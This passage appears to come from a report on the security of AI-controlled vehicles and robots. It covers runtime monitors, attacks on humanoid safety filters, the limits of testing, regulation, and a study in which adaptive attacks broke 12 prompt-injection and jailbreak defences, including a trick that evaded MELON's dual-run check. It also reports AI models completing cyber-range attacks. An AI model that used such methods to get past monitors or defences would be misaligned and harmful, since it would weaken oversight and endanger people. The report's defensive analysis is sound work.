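Verification programs have since handled much larger networks. In 2022, an annual competition for such programs included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For this network, though, the programs had to prove something much narrower: that very small changes to the pixels of one particular picture would not change its label. Randomized smoothing gives the same kind of guarantee.

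Network size alone is therefore a poor measure of progress. A proof about 300 neurons that covers every case in which another aircraft approaches from the left may be more useful to a safety engineer than a proof about millions of parameters that covers a single photograph. Faster computers will allow proofs about larger networks, but they won't solve the lack of a precise definition of a pedestrian.

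### A simple controller in reserve

The usual answer is to stop trying to verify the complex controller and to limit what it can do. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known version in 2001 under the name Simplex. It combines a complex controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple one that engineers understand thoroughly and a runtime monitor that chooses between them. In a car, it would work like this:

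1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the car to a safe stop if the car carried out that action until the next check.
3. If so, the car carries it out. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.
4. The complex controller regains control only when the car is well inside the safe limits again.

For an obstacle that isn't moving, the monitor's calculation can be a single line. It should brake when the distance to the obstacle falls to

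D = v × t + v² / (2a) + m,

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect (including the wait for the next check), a the rate at which the car can slow down and m a safety margin. The formula assumes that the car doesn't speed up during the delay.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) on a dry road and brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. With a margin of 5 metres, D is 10 + 33.3 + 5, or about 48 metres. Beyond that distance, the driving program can control the car without restriction. Even if an intruder takes over the program, the monitor will stop the car 5 metres short of the obstacle, provided that the intruder can't reach the monitor or the brakes. Engineers can prove this without knowing anything about the neural network.

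The proof depends on the value of a, which is much lower on ice. The table shows what happens if engineers set the monitor for one road surface and the car is driving on the other.

| Braking rate the monitor assumes | Brakes at | On a dry road (6 m/s²) | On ice (2 m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² | 48 m | Stops 5 m short | Hits the obstacle at 57 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 115 m | Stops 72 m short | Stops 5 m short |

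The cautious setting is safe on both roads, but in normal traffic the car would keep braking needlessly. Simplex removes the need to trust the driving program, but its monitor still relies on sensors to measure the distance to the obstacle. Like RoboGuard, it can't protect a pedestrian whom an attacker has hidden from those sensors.

HACMS used a monitor of this kind in its last phase. The engineers gave both aircraft a geofence, a program that overrides everything else to keep an aircraft inside a set area. On the Little Bird, they proved this software correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering, a protection that the safety controllers at the Saudi plant lacked. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera infected before delivery could take the helicopter out of its area. A geofence is far easier to define than a pedestrian, because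 its boundary is a list of coordinates.

### Safety filters on a humanoid robot

Humanoid robots are harder to monitor. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked seven versions of a safety filter, which receives each planned movement from the robot's controller. If the robot is too close to an obstacle, or approaching it too fast, the filter calculates the smallest change to the movement that will make the robot safer at a required rate. The filters belong to three families (the Safe Set Algorithm, the Sublevel Safe Set and control barrier functions), and four of the seven can relax the requirement when the robot can't meet it.

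Engineers have to choose the required rate in advance, and they can set it too low or too high. Suppose a robot's hand is 5 centimetres from a shelf and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. It must slow down at a rate of at least 10 metres per second squared to stop in time. If the filter requires only 6, the hand can hit the shelf at 0.63 metres per second. If the filter requires 20 and the arm can manage only 15, the calculation has no solution, although 15 would have been enough. Real filters use a score that combines distance and speed, but the same problem arises. A filter that can relax its requirement will always find some movement, but that movement may not prevent the collision.

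The attackers in this study are ordinary users who ask the robot to do something extra in the middle of another task, without ever breaking into it. In the paper's example, a robot is delivering medicine in a hospital when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water as well. Each task is safe on its own, but fetching the water leaves the robot's arm in a position from which the filter can't prevent a collision during the delivery.

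Bao and colleagues assume that these attackers know which filter the robot uses, how its makers have set it, where the obstacles are, and where the original task starts and ends. An attacker could learn the settings by buying the same model of robot and reverse-engineering its software. The researchers also assume that the robot accepts new tasks before finishing the current one.

In simulation, the team found successful attacks on all seven filters. They then repeated one randomly chosen attack per filter on a real Unitree G1, and all seven produced the same failure as in simulation. In one case, they varied the required rate. Raising it prevented the collision at first, but raising it further made the attack work again because the part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow, which could not respond as strongly.

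These tests show that such attacks exist, but not that they are common. The team took the attacks on the real robot from simplified simulations, in which they chose the obstacle's position as well as the extra task. A hospital visitor usually can't move the furniture to make an attack work. In a separate test of their search program, SIREN, the team used only scenarios that they already knew to be vulnerable. Of the extra tasks SIREN tried, 65.5 per cent caused a failure, compared with 35.2 per cent of tasks picked at random. (According to the abstract, SIREN found three times as many attacks, but the results give 1.86 times.) The figure for random tasks is also worrying, because an honest user in such a scenario could cause the failure by accident.

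The results don't refute Simplex, because these filters lack its most important step. They calculate the robot's next movement without checking whether it will still be able to avoid a collision afterwards. The braking rule does check this, since D includes the whole distance the car needs to stop. This check is feasible for a car approaching a stationary obstacle, because the car's speed and distance from the obstacle describe most of the danger. It is harder for a humanoid, which can hold its hand in the same place with its arm in many different positions, each with different limits on how fast it can move away. Several parts of its body may also be close to different obstacles.

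Bao and colleagues suggest that robots should refuse to insert new tasks into ones already scheduled. That would make the attack much harder, but a hospital robot would be less useful if it could not respond to a new request in the middle of a task. They also propose filters that adjust their settings to the task and the surroundings. They consider it an unsolved research problem to build a filter that looks ahead and guarantees that the robot will always have a safe movement available.

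Stopping a humanoid robot safely is also difficult. Bao and colleagues propose an additional monitor that halts the robot after a collision, but they warn that a conventional emergency stop can make it fall over. The monitor would therefore need a controller that can stop the robot while keeping it balanced, which is a much more complicated program than one that applies a car's brakes.

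## How much evidence would justify confidence

The HACMS red team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt quadcopter and failed. This is good evidence of its security, but it doesn't give the probability that the next attacker will fail. Engineers can calculate the probability of accidents, and companies often rely on accident records to argue that driverless cars are safe.

### Counting hours without a failure

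Suppose a machine has the same small chance p of failing in every hour, independently of all other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean hours can rule out any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely, say less than 5 per cent. The largest value the tester can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

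After 1,000 clean hours, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the machine fails less than three times in 1,000 hours.

For equipment that lives depend on, such as flight controls, a common target is one failure in a billion hours. To support a claim that equipment meets this target, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 machines running continuously. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If a system just met that target, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and with ten the average wait would be about 114,000 years.

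Engineers also repair faults as they find them, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement using data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault appears more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

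Driverless cars have an easier target, because people compare them with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The cars will probably have some fatal crashes, and estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would then take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so a few million miles may be enough for those.

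Fleets have grown since then. Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars in May 2026, and at the same pace, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in less than four months. But the calculation applies to one version of the software. MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organisation, warns that after an update, earlier miles may no longer show how safe a car is. A company can argue that a small update leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged, but its confidence then depends on that argument as well as on the miles.

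### An attacker chooses the input

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the conditions the machine will meet in use. That assumption fails when an attacker looks for a condition the testers missed. Suppose one input in a trillion triggers a flaw in a car's vision software. The chance that the flaw appears in a billion random tests is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. Whoever finds the input can use it every time.

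This flaw would be a minor problem if cars met it only by chance. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each processing ten pictures a second for ten hours a day, would meet it about once every nine months. But an attacker who knows the right picture can trigger the flaw in every car that drives past.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* about a failure that happens by accident one time in a million. They explain that security engineers prefer to plan for the worst case because attackers keep changing their methods, which makes past records a poor guide to what they will try next.

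Attackers can also follow clues instead of searching at random. A 12-digit combination lock has a trillion combinations, so a thief guessing blindly needs half a trillion attempts on average. If the lock clicks at each correct digit, the thief needs at most 120. An attacker can get similar clues from an image-recognition model, because its probabilities shift slightly with every change to the picture. Random testing is still useful because it removes the flaws that are easiest to find by chance, but it is little help in predicting how quickly an attacker with such clues will find the rest.

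### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

A better test would use attackers who adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models this way, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. Almost no attacks had succeeded in most of the original evaluations, which used fixed lists of known attacks or automated searches not designed for the defence in question.

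In the team's automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored the model's responses and used the most promising texts to write better ones. One version calculated changes from the model's internal numbers, much like the attacks on images. Another trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they succeeded, and a third used a language model to vary the best texts over many generations. The fourth method was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences.

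| Type of defence | Name | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added instructions or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Added instructions or markers | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
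| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | over 80% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker had substituted, which was about as high as with no defence. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

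Attacks on MELON show how knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with an unrelated request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing a planted instruction. Attackers who knew this wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run.

On a selected group of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors as a group succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them were trying.

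The experiments favored the attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked the filters, they let the search program see each filter's confidence scores. The experiments also involved text and office tasks, not robots. In practice, a filter may still stop an attacker with little skill or patience. But the results show that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who adapts.

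This weakens some of the encouraging results for robots. For example, Samarakoon and colleagues told the models to ignore text in pictures, but nobody had optimised the printed notes to overcome that instruction. The evidence for RoboGuard is stronger because its developers also attacked it using knowledge of its internal workings. Even so, a team that missed a weakness when designing a defence may miss it again when attacking it. Nasr and colleagues therefore want developers to make it easy for outsiders to attack their defences.

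### Why a good result goes out of date

Attackers also gain new tools after a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Those rates correspond to 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth per year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The exact rates are uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and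 the new models solved nearly all of them.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. By May 2026, a version of Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's two ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Neither range had active defences.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It had stronger protections and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved it in every attempt it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

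Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes important limits to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security staff were watching the network. One of Windows' password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

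A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost only $168, or about $11 an hour, whereas the Jeep attack took years of skilled work. Zero Energy contained no cars, so these figures don't measure how much cheaper it has become to attack one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer, because the security firm tests models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the top category.

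Access to these abilities spreads quickly. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the best models at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months in its earlier measurements. Anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards. AI agents attacked real systems in 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

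Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, but the benefit depends on how fast they can install the repairs. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That is difficult for a car, a robot or a chemical plant, because a hasty update can itself cause an accident. Frequent updates also make it harder to collect evidence about accidents. A robotaxi company that wants 275 million miles on one version of its software must leave the cars unchanged for months, but it may have to update them every week to keep intruders out.

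### What a security case could contain

A company can't remove this conflict, but it can state openly which evidence supports which claim. Nuclear and offshore oil companies in Britain have long had to write safety cases, in which they use evidence to argue that a plant is safe enough to operate. In a security case, a company would use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough from attacks. The table gives invented examples of what a security case could contain for a fleet of 4,000 driverless taxis.

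| Part | Example | What could make it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated attackers | A criminal group with $1 million, our source code and one stolen staff password | A hostile state, or two employees working together |
| Proofs | The entertainment system can't write to the driving computer's memory | Hardware that doesn't work as its maker describes |
| Red-team results | Ten experts using the best available AI models tried for three months and could not control a moving car | A method the red team didn't try |
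| Limits on damage | No single login can send commands to more than 200 cars | A flaw that lets an intruder take over one group after another |
| Tested recovery | In last month's drill, staff cut off the command server in four minutes and every car left the traffic lane | An attack during a blackout, when staff can't reach the cars |
| Expiry date | Six months from now, or at the next major update | A sudden advance in attack methods |

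The description of the attackers determines what all the other evidence means. The HACMS results, for example, are not evidence about resistance to radio jamming. A description based on the attackers' budget also needs regular revision, because what the money can buy changes. A million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs like those on Zero Energy, at $168 each. Judging by AISI's predictions, no model available a year earlier could have completed Zero Energy.

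Some kinds of evidence stay valid longer than others. A red-team result may lose much of its value when a better AI model appears. A proof holds as long as the code and hardware stay the same and its assumptions are true. A limit on damage may last longest, because it doesn't depend on keeping every intruder out. At the braking example's invented rate of one death per 200 moving cars, limiting an order to 200 cars instead of the whole fleet would reduce deaths from about 20 to about one.

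A company can easily promise that it will recover from an attack, so the claim is convincing only if a drill supports it. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to isolate and restore compromised systems while keeping critical services running, and to practise their response. The San Francisco blackout showed that a drill for a taxi fleet would have to include hundreds of cars at once. That would disrupt traffic, so a company might run most of the drill in simulation and test smaller groups on the road.

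An expiry date means the company has to repeat the tests even when nothing has gone wrong. According to Engadget, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured is a rough guide for setting the next expiry date. If a red team uses the best AI model available, people without access to it may be able to download an equally capable one about half a year later. Renewing the case that often would be expensive, particularly for small companies, but they could repeat the red-team tests more often than the proofs.

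A security case can also create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. He attributed this partly to a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. A company that has never suffered a major attack could easily make the same mistake. An independent team with access to the design should therefore try to refute the case, and should be rewarded if it succeeds.

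### The cost of waiting

Collecting this evidence takes time, and human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction in the United States. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and become 90 per cent safer by 2035. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. In the model, early introduction saves 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 for late introduction.

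Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined. An important reason is that they expected the cars to improve faster with more driving. But RAND stresses that the model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. RAND also lists cybersecurity as a separate issue, so the estimates don't account for attacks. It discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and says this didn't influence the work.

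Crash data now offer some support for their optimism. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company analysed its own cars, and the result depends on how well the human figures match the roads where those cars drive. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a record with no deaths would be unremarkable. The data also don't show what happens when someone attacks the whole fleet.

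An attack would have to be enormous to cancel the benefit in RAND's scenarios. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. At an average of 30 miles per hour, about 11 million vehicles are moving at a typical moment. If 80 per cent of them were driverless and one false order made them all brake, the invented rate of one death per 200 moving cars would give about 46,000 deaths. RAND's two scenarios differ by 520,000 lives, so it would take about 11 such attacks by 2070 to cancel the benefit. Each would have to reach every driverless car in the country, whoever made it.

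The argument for early introduction therefore holds even on a pessimistic view of attacks, if the alternative is to wait 20 years. But few security measures take that long. Spread evenly over the 20 years, the gap is 26,000 lives for each year of delay. If a company needed three months to limit every login to a small group of cars, delaying all driverless cars for those months would, at that rate, lead to about 6,500 more deaths. The delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than about a one-in-seven chance of the 46,000-death attack. In practice it would lead to far fewer deaths, because the company could do the work while its fleet was still small and keep its existing cars on the road.

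Average figures also leave out how a society responds to many deaths on one day. In RAND's article, Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. China stopped issuing new licences after the Wuhan stoppage, in which police reported no injuries. A deadly attack would probably lead to a longer pause in licensing, so weak security can delay the benefits of driverless cars.

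Insurers face the same problem with shared flaws. They can pay for ordinary crashes out of everyone's premiums because only a small share of customers crash in any year. If a single attack hits every insured car at once, the premiums won't cover the claims. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that some large attacks may be uninsurable, and suggests that governments consider backing the insurers financially.

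Regulators could tie the required evidence to the number of cars that one break-in can reach, which would spare them much of the choice between waiting and taking the risk. A company with 200 cars could start with a short security case and gain the road experience that Kalra and Groves consider so valuable. Before a single login or update could reach 200,000 cars, the company would need much stronger evidence, including a recent test attack by outsiders and a recovery drill at realistic scale.

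## Rules that must be met before deployment: UN Regulation 155 and its counterparts

Carmakers in much of the world already have to give the authorities evidence about cybersecurity before they can sell a new model. The main international rule is UN Regulation 155, which a vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted in 2020. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit.

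The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new models in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement behind it. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. In 2024, Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because adapting the older car's electronics to meet the regulation would have cost too much.

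### An audit of the company, then of the car

A national authority first audits the manufacturer's cyber security management system, its procedures for finding, assessing and reducing risks. These procedures must cover a model from its development until the last car of that model is off the road. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

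The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type, a group of vehicles with essentially the same electronic design. It must assess every relevant risk, including the 67 examples in an annex, such as forged diagnostic messages and dishonest staff with access to a server. For each risk it must apply the protection listed in the annex or another suitable one. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It may run these tests with the manufacturer.

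The annex mentions interference with sensors but not altered road signs or corrupted training data. A manufacturer must still consider these last two if they are relevant, but an assessor working through the annex won't be reminded to ask about them.

After a vehicle model goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. It must deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days, so an authority would have to judge whether a nine-month delay, as with the Jeep, was reasonable.

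### A false update, from risk assessment to approval

Regulation 155 doesn't prescribe how a manufacturer should assess a risk such as an attacker sending a false update to 500,000 of its cars. Many companies use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021.

Engineers first describe the damage, for instance that cars brake hard on a motorway, and rate its impact on safety, money, operation and privacy. They then work out how an attacker could cause it and rate how feasible each route is, for example by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A company can combine the two ratings in a table or a formula such as

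risk = 1 + I × F,

where I is the impact, from 0 (negligible) to 2 (severe), and F the feasibility, from 0 (very low) to 2 (high). The result lies between 1 and 5.

An update that could kill somebody has an impact of 2. If only a contractor's password protects the update server, the engineers might rate the attack's feasibility as medium, or 1.5, which gives a risk of 4. They then require every update to carry a digital signature made with a key that never leaves its chip. If this lowers the feasibility to 1, the risk falls to 3, and the company has to reduce it further or justify accepting it.

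This calculation doesn't include the 500,000 cars. The standard's safety scale ends at life-threatening or fatal injuries to a road user, so an update that kills one person and an update that kills thousands both score 2. A company may add a category for the number of cars, but the standard doesn't require one. Regulation 155's list of possible effects includes unsafe operation and functions that stop working, but it also omits how many vehicles an attack reaches.

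The annex lists several ways a false update could arise. The table shows what an authority could learn about three of them by testing one car.

| Origin of the false update | Protection the annex requires | What a test on one car can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker sends forged software to the car | Secure update procedures | Whether the car rejects software without a valid signature |
| An attacker alters the software before the company signs it | Secure update procedures | Very little, because the signature is genuine |
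| An attacker obtains the signing key | Security controls for storing keys | Very little, because the car is right to trust the key |

For the second and third, the authority relies on documents and its audit of the company. These cases are also more dangerous for a fleet, because every car would accept the update.

UN Regulation 156 requires a second audited management system, this one for software updates. The manufacturer must determine which cars an update is for, whether it is compatible with them, and whether it changes anything that the authority approved. If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protects drivers from a failed installation, but a malicious update with a genuine signature would install correctly and so would not trigger the safeguard. Neither regulation limits how many cars may receive an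 update at once.

If the sample car rejects the forged software and the documents are in order, the authority can approve the model. It has then confirmed that the company identified the risk and put suitable protection in place, but has not established how long a skilled team would need to get past that protection.

### Why the rule contains no number

Regulation 155 doesn't set a numerical level of resistance to cyberattacks. Each approval authority chooses its own minimum levels and enters them in a secure database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval using them, and other authorities can comment. An approval from one country also counts in the others that apply the regulation, which gives manufacturers a reason to look for a lenient authority. Critics of European vehicle approval complained about this after Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light in 2015. The database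 should make large differences visible to other authorities, but it doesn't help a buyer compare two cars.

Engineers have no agreed unit for resistance to attack, the way they have metres for braking distance. A fixed set of test attacks would also go out of date, and manufacturers could design their cars to pass it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers, the Netherlands made a related argument about AI in October 2026. It proposed that authorities audit how companies train, test and change their AI, which would avoid special tests for each product and a new approval for every updated model.

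Cost matters to the manufacturers too. In September 2026, three industry associations objected to a proposal that would set which authority may issue which certificates. They said it could force companies to have the same management system approved two or three times.

The critics' best reply is that a company can follow its procedures and still sell an insecure car, just as the Nimrod aircraft caught fire despite having a safety case. A regulator could also set useful numerical limits without being able to measure security as a whole. It could make limits like those in the invented security case binding, such as 200 cars per login, and an auditor could check them.

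China's mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495, already combines the two approaches. It has applied to new models since January 2026. It requires a management system and sets technical requirements with test methods, such as checking whether a car accepts a tampered update. These tests set a clear minimum, but they are weaker evidence of security against attackers who adapt, as the 12 broken defences for language models showed.

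It is hard to tell how much Regulation 155 has improved security. The Nissan Leaf that PCAutomotive broke into dates from 2020, before the rule applied. Kaspersky did not name the carmaker whose servers its auditors entered, so outsiders can't check whether that carmaker held a certificate.

### New rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. The first, Regulation 185, belongs to the 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in late 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July. There are 62 parties, so blocking it would take 13 objections. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the vote was unanimous, so that many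 objections are unlikely. An official told the news agency AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

The second set, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Member countries don't have to recognise each other's approvals, and they decide how much of the text to adopt. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that can't adopt the regulation only has to notify the UN forum in writing and give its reasons. NHTSA's own guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and the agency is collecting comments on an update until July 2027.

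Both texts require an audited safety management system, tests, monitoring after sale and a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, notes that they do so without prescribing a single measure of performance. The co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Their general aim is for a car to be at least as safe as one with a competent and careful human driver.

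The new rules rely on the older ones for security. *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle security vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes cybersecurity as a duty throughout a vehicle's life, consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report any cyber threat they identify against a safety-relevant control unit. It aligns these reports with Regulation 155 "where this Regulation is applied", so much would depend on national law in the United States.

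The drafters left remote assistance and connectivity for a second phase of work. They also postponed deciding how to treat a minimal risk condition when the place chosen for the stop may have contributed to a collision. Canada has proposed listing the traffic lane as a possible stopping place, alongside the hard shoulder and a parking space. Stopping in the lane may be unavoidable for a single car, but the proposal would also allow what happened in Wuhan.

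China has been preparing a stricter national standard. In June 2026 the finished text was going through the approval procedure, 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. The standard will contain more detailed requirements for level 3 and level 4 cars than the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The approval draft, which 凤凰网 dates to 16 June, requires a car to cope by itself when communication or remote assistance fails.

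That requirement addresses the apparent cause of the Wuhan stoppage, though the final wording and tests may differ from a press summary. It concerns a missing signal, which is a different problem from an intruder sending false orders over a working connection. To handle false orders, the car has to recognise them as false.

### Banning suppliers by country

The American rule on connected vehicles, which the Department of Commerce issued in January 2025, bans the sale of passenger cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. The department feared that the Chinese or Russian government could force suppliers to hand over data or manipulate cars remotely.

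The American rule addresses the danger that a government could order a manufacturer to send a harmful update to every car of its brand. Regulation 155 offers little protection against such an order because it relies on the manufacturer to assess risks and protect the signing key. But the American rule doesn't require the software it still allows to be tested for flaws. It would not have stopped the Jeep attack, because the Jeep's entertainment unit came from Harman, an American supplier.

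### European rules for robots and power plants

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with attacks on trained models. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against corrupted training data, corrupted models and adversarial examples. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It sets no numerical threshold for resistance to attack.

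High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers of these systems must comply by 2 December 2027, and providers of high-risk AI built into products with their own EU safety laws must comply by 2 August 2028. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both deadlines to these dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

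Article 15 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the existing approval system and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The law may therefore require a trained model that balances a heating network to resist adversarial examples before it requires the same of a model that recognises pedestrians.

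For robots, the EU Machinery Regulation takes effect sooner, on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer must design a machine so that connecting another device to it can't create a dangerous situation. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create such a situation. This would cover a factory robot arm that takes orders from a hijacked computer on the same network. Manufacturers could argue that a new attack method wasn't foreseeable, but after UniPwn and UniBLEed they couldn't easily argue that about an attack over Bluetooth.

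The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection, including consumer robots and many industrial controllers, but not type-approved cars. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they may not put products with known exploitable flaws on the market, and they must supply security updates, normally for at least five years. In principle, the ban on known flaws would stop a company from selling new robots with keys that researchers had already published.

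The Act also requires products to protect their essential functions after an incident and to limit the harm they do to other devices and networks, for example by spreading a worm. But most manufacturers may assess their own products, and the main duties generally don't apply to equipment already in use. A controller installed in a heating plant in 2020 could keep its default password for decades unless its owner changes it.

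### No proof for a whole fleet

None of these rules requires a company to prove that a whole fleet would survive a simultaneous attack. Regulation 155 comes closest among those already in force, because it requires recovery measures for servers that provide critical services. But none of the rules requires companies to test what thousands of cars would do until the servers are restored.

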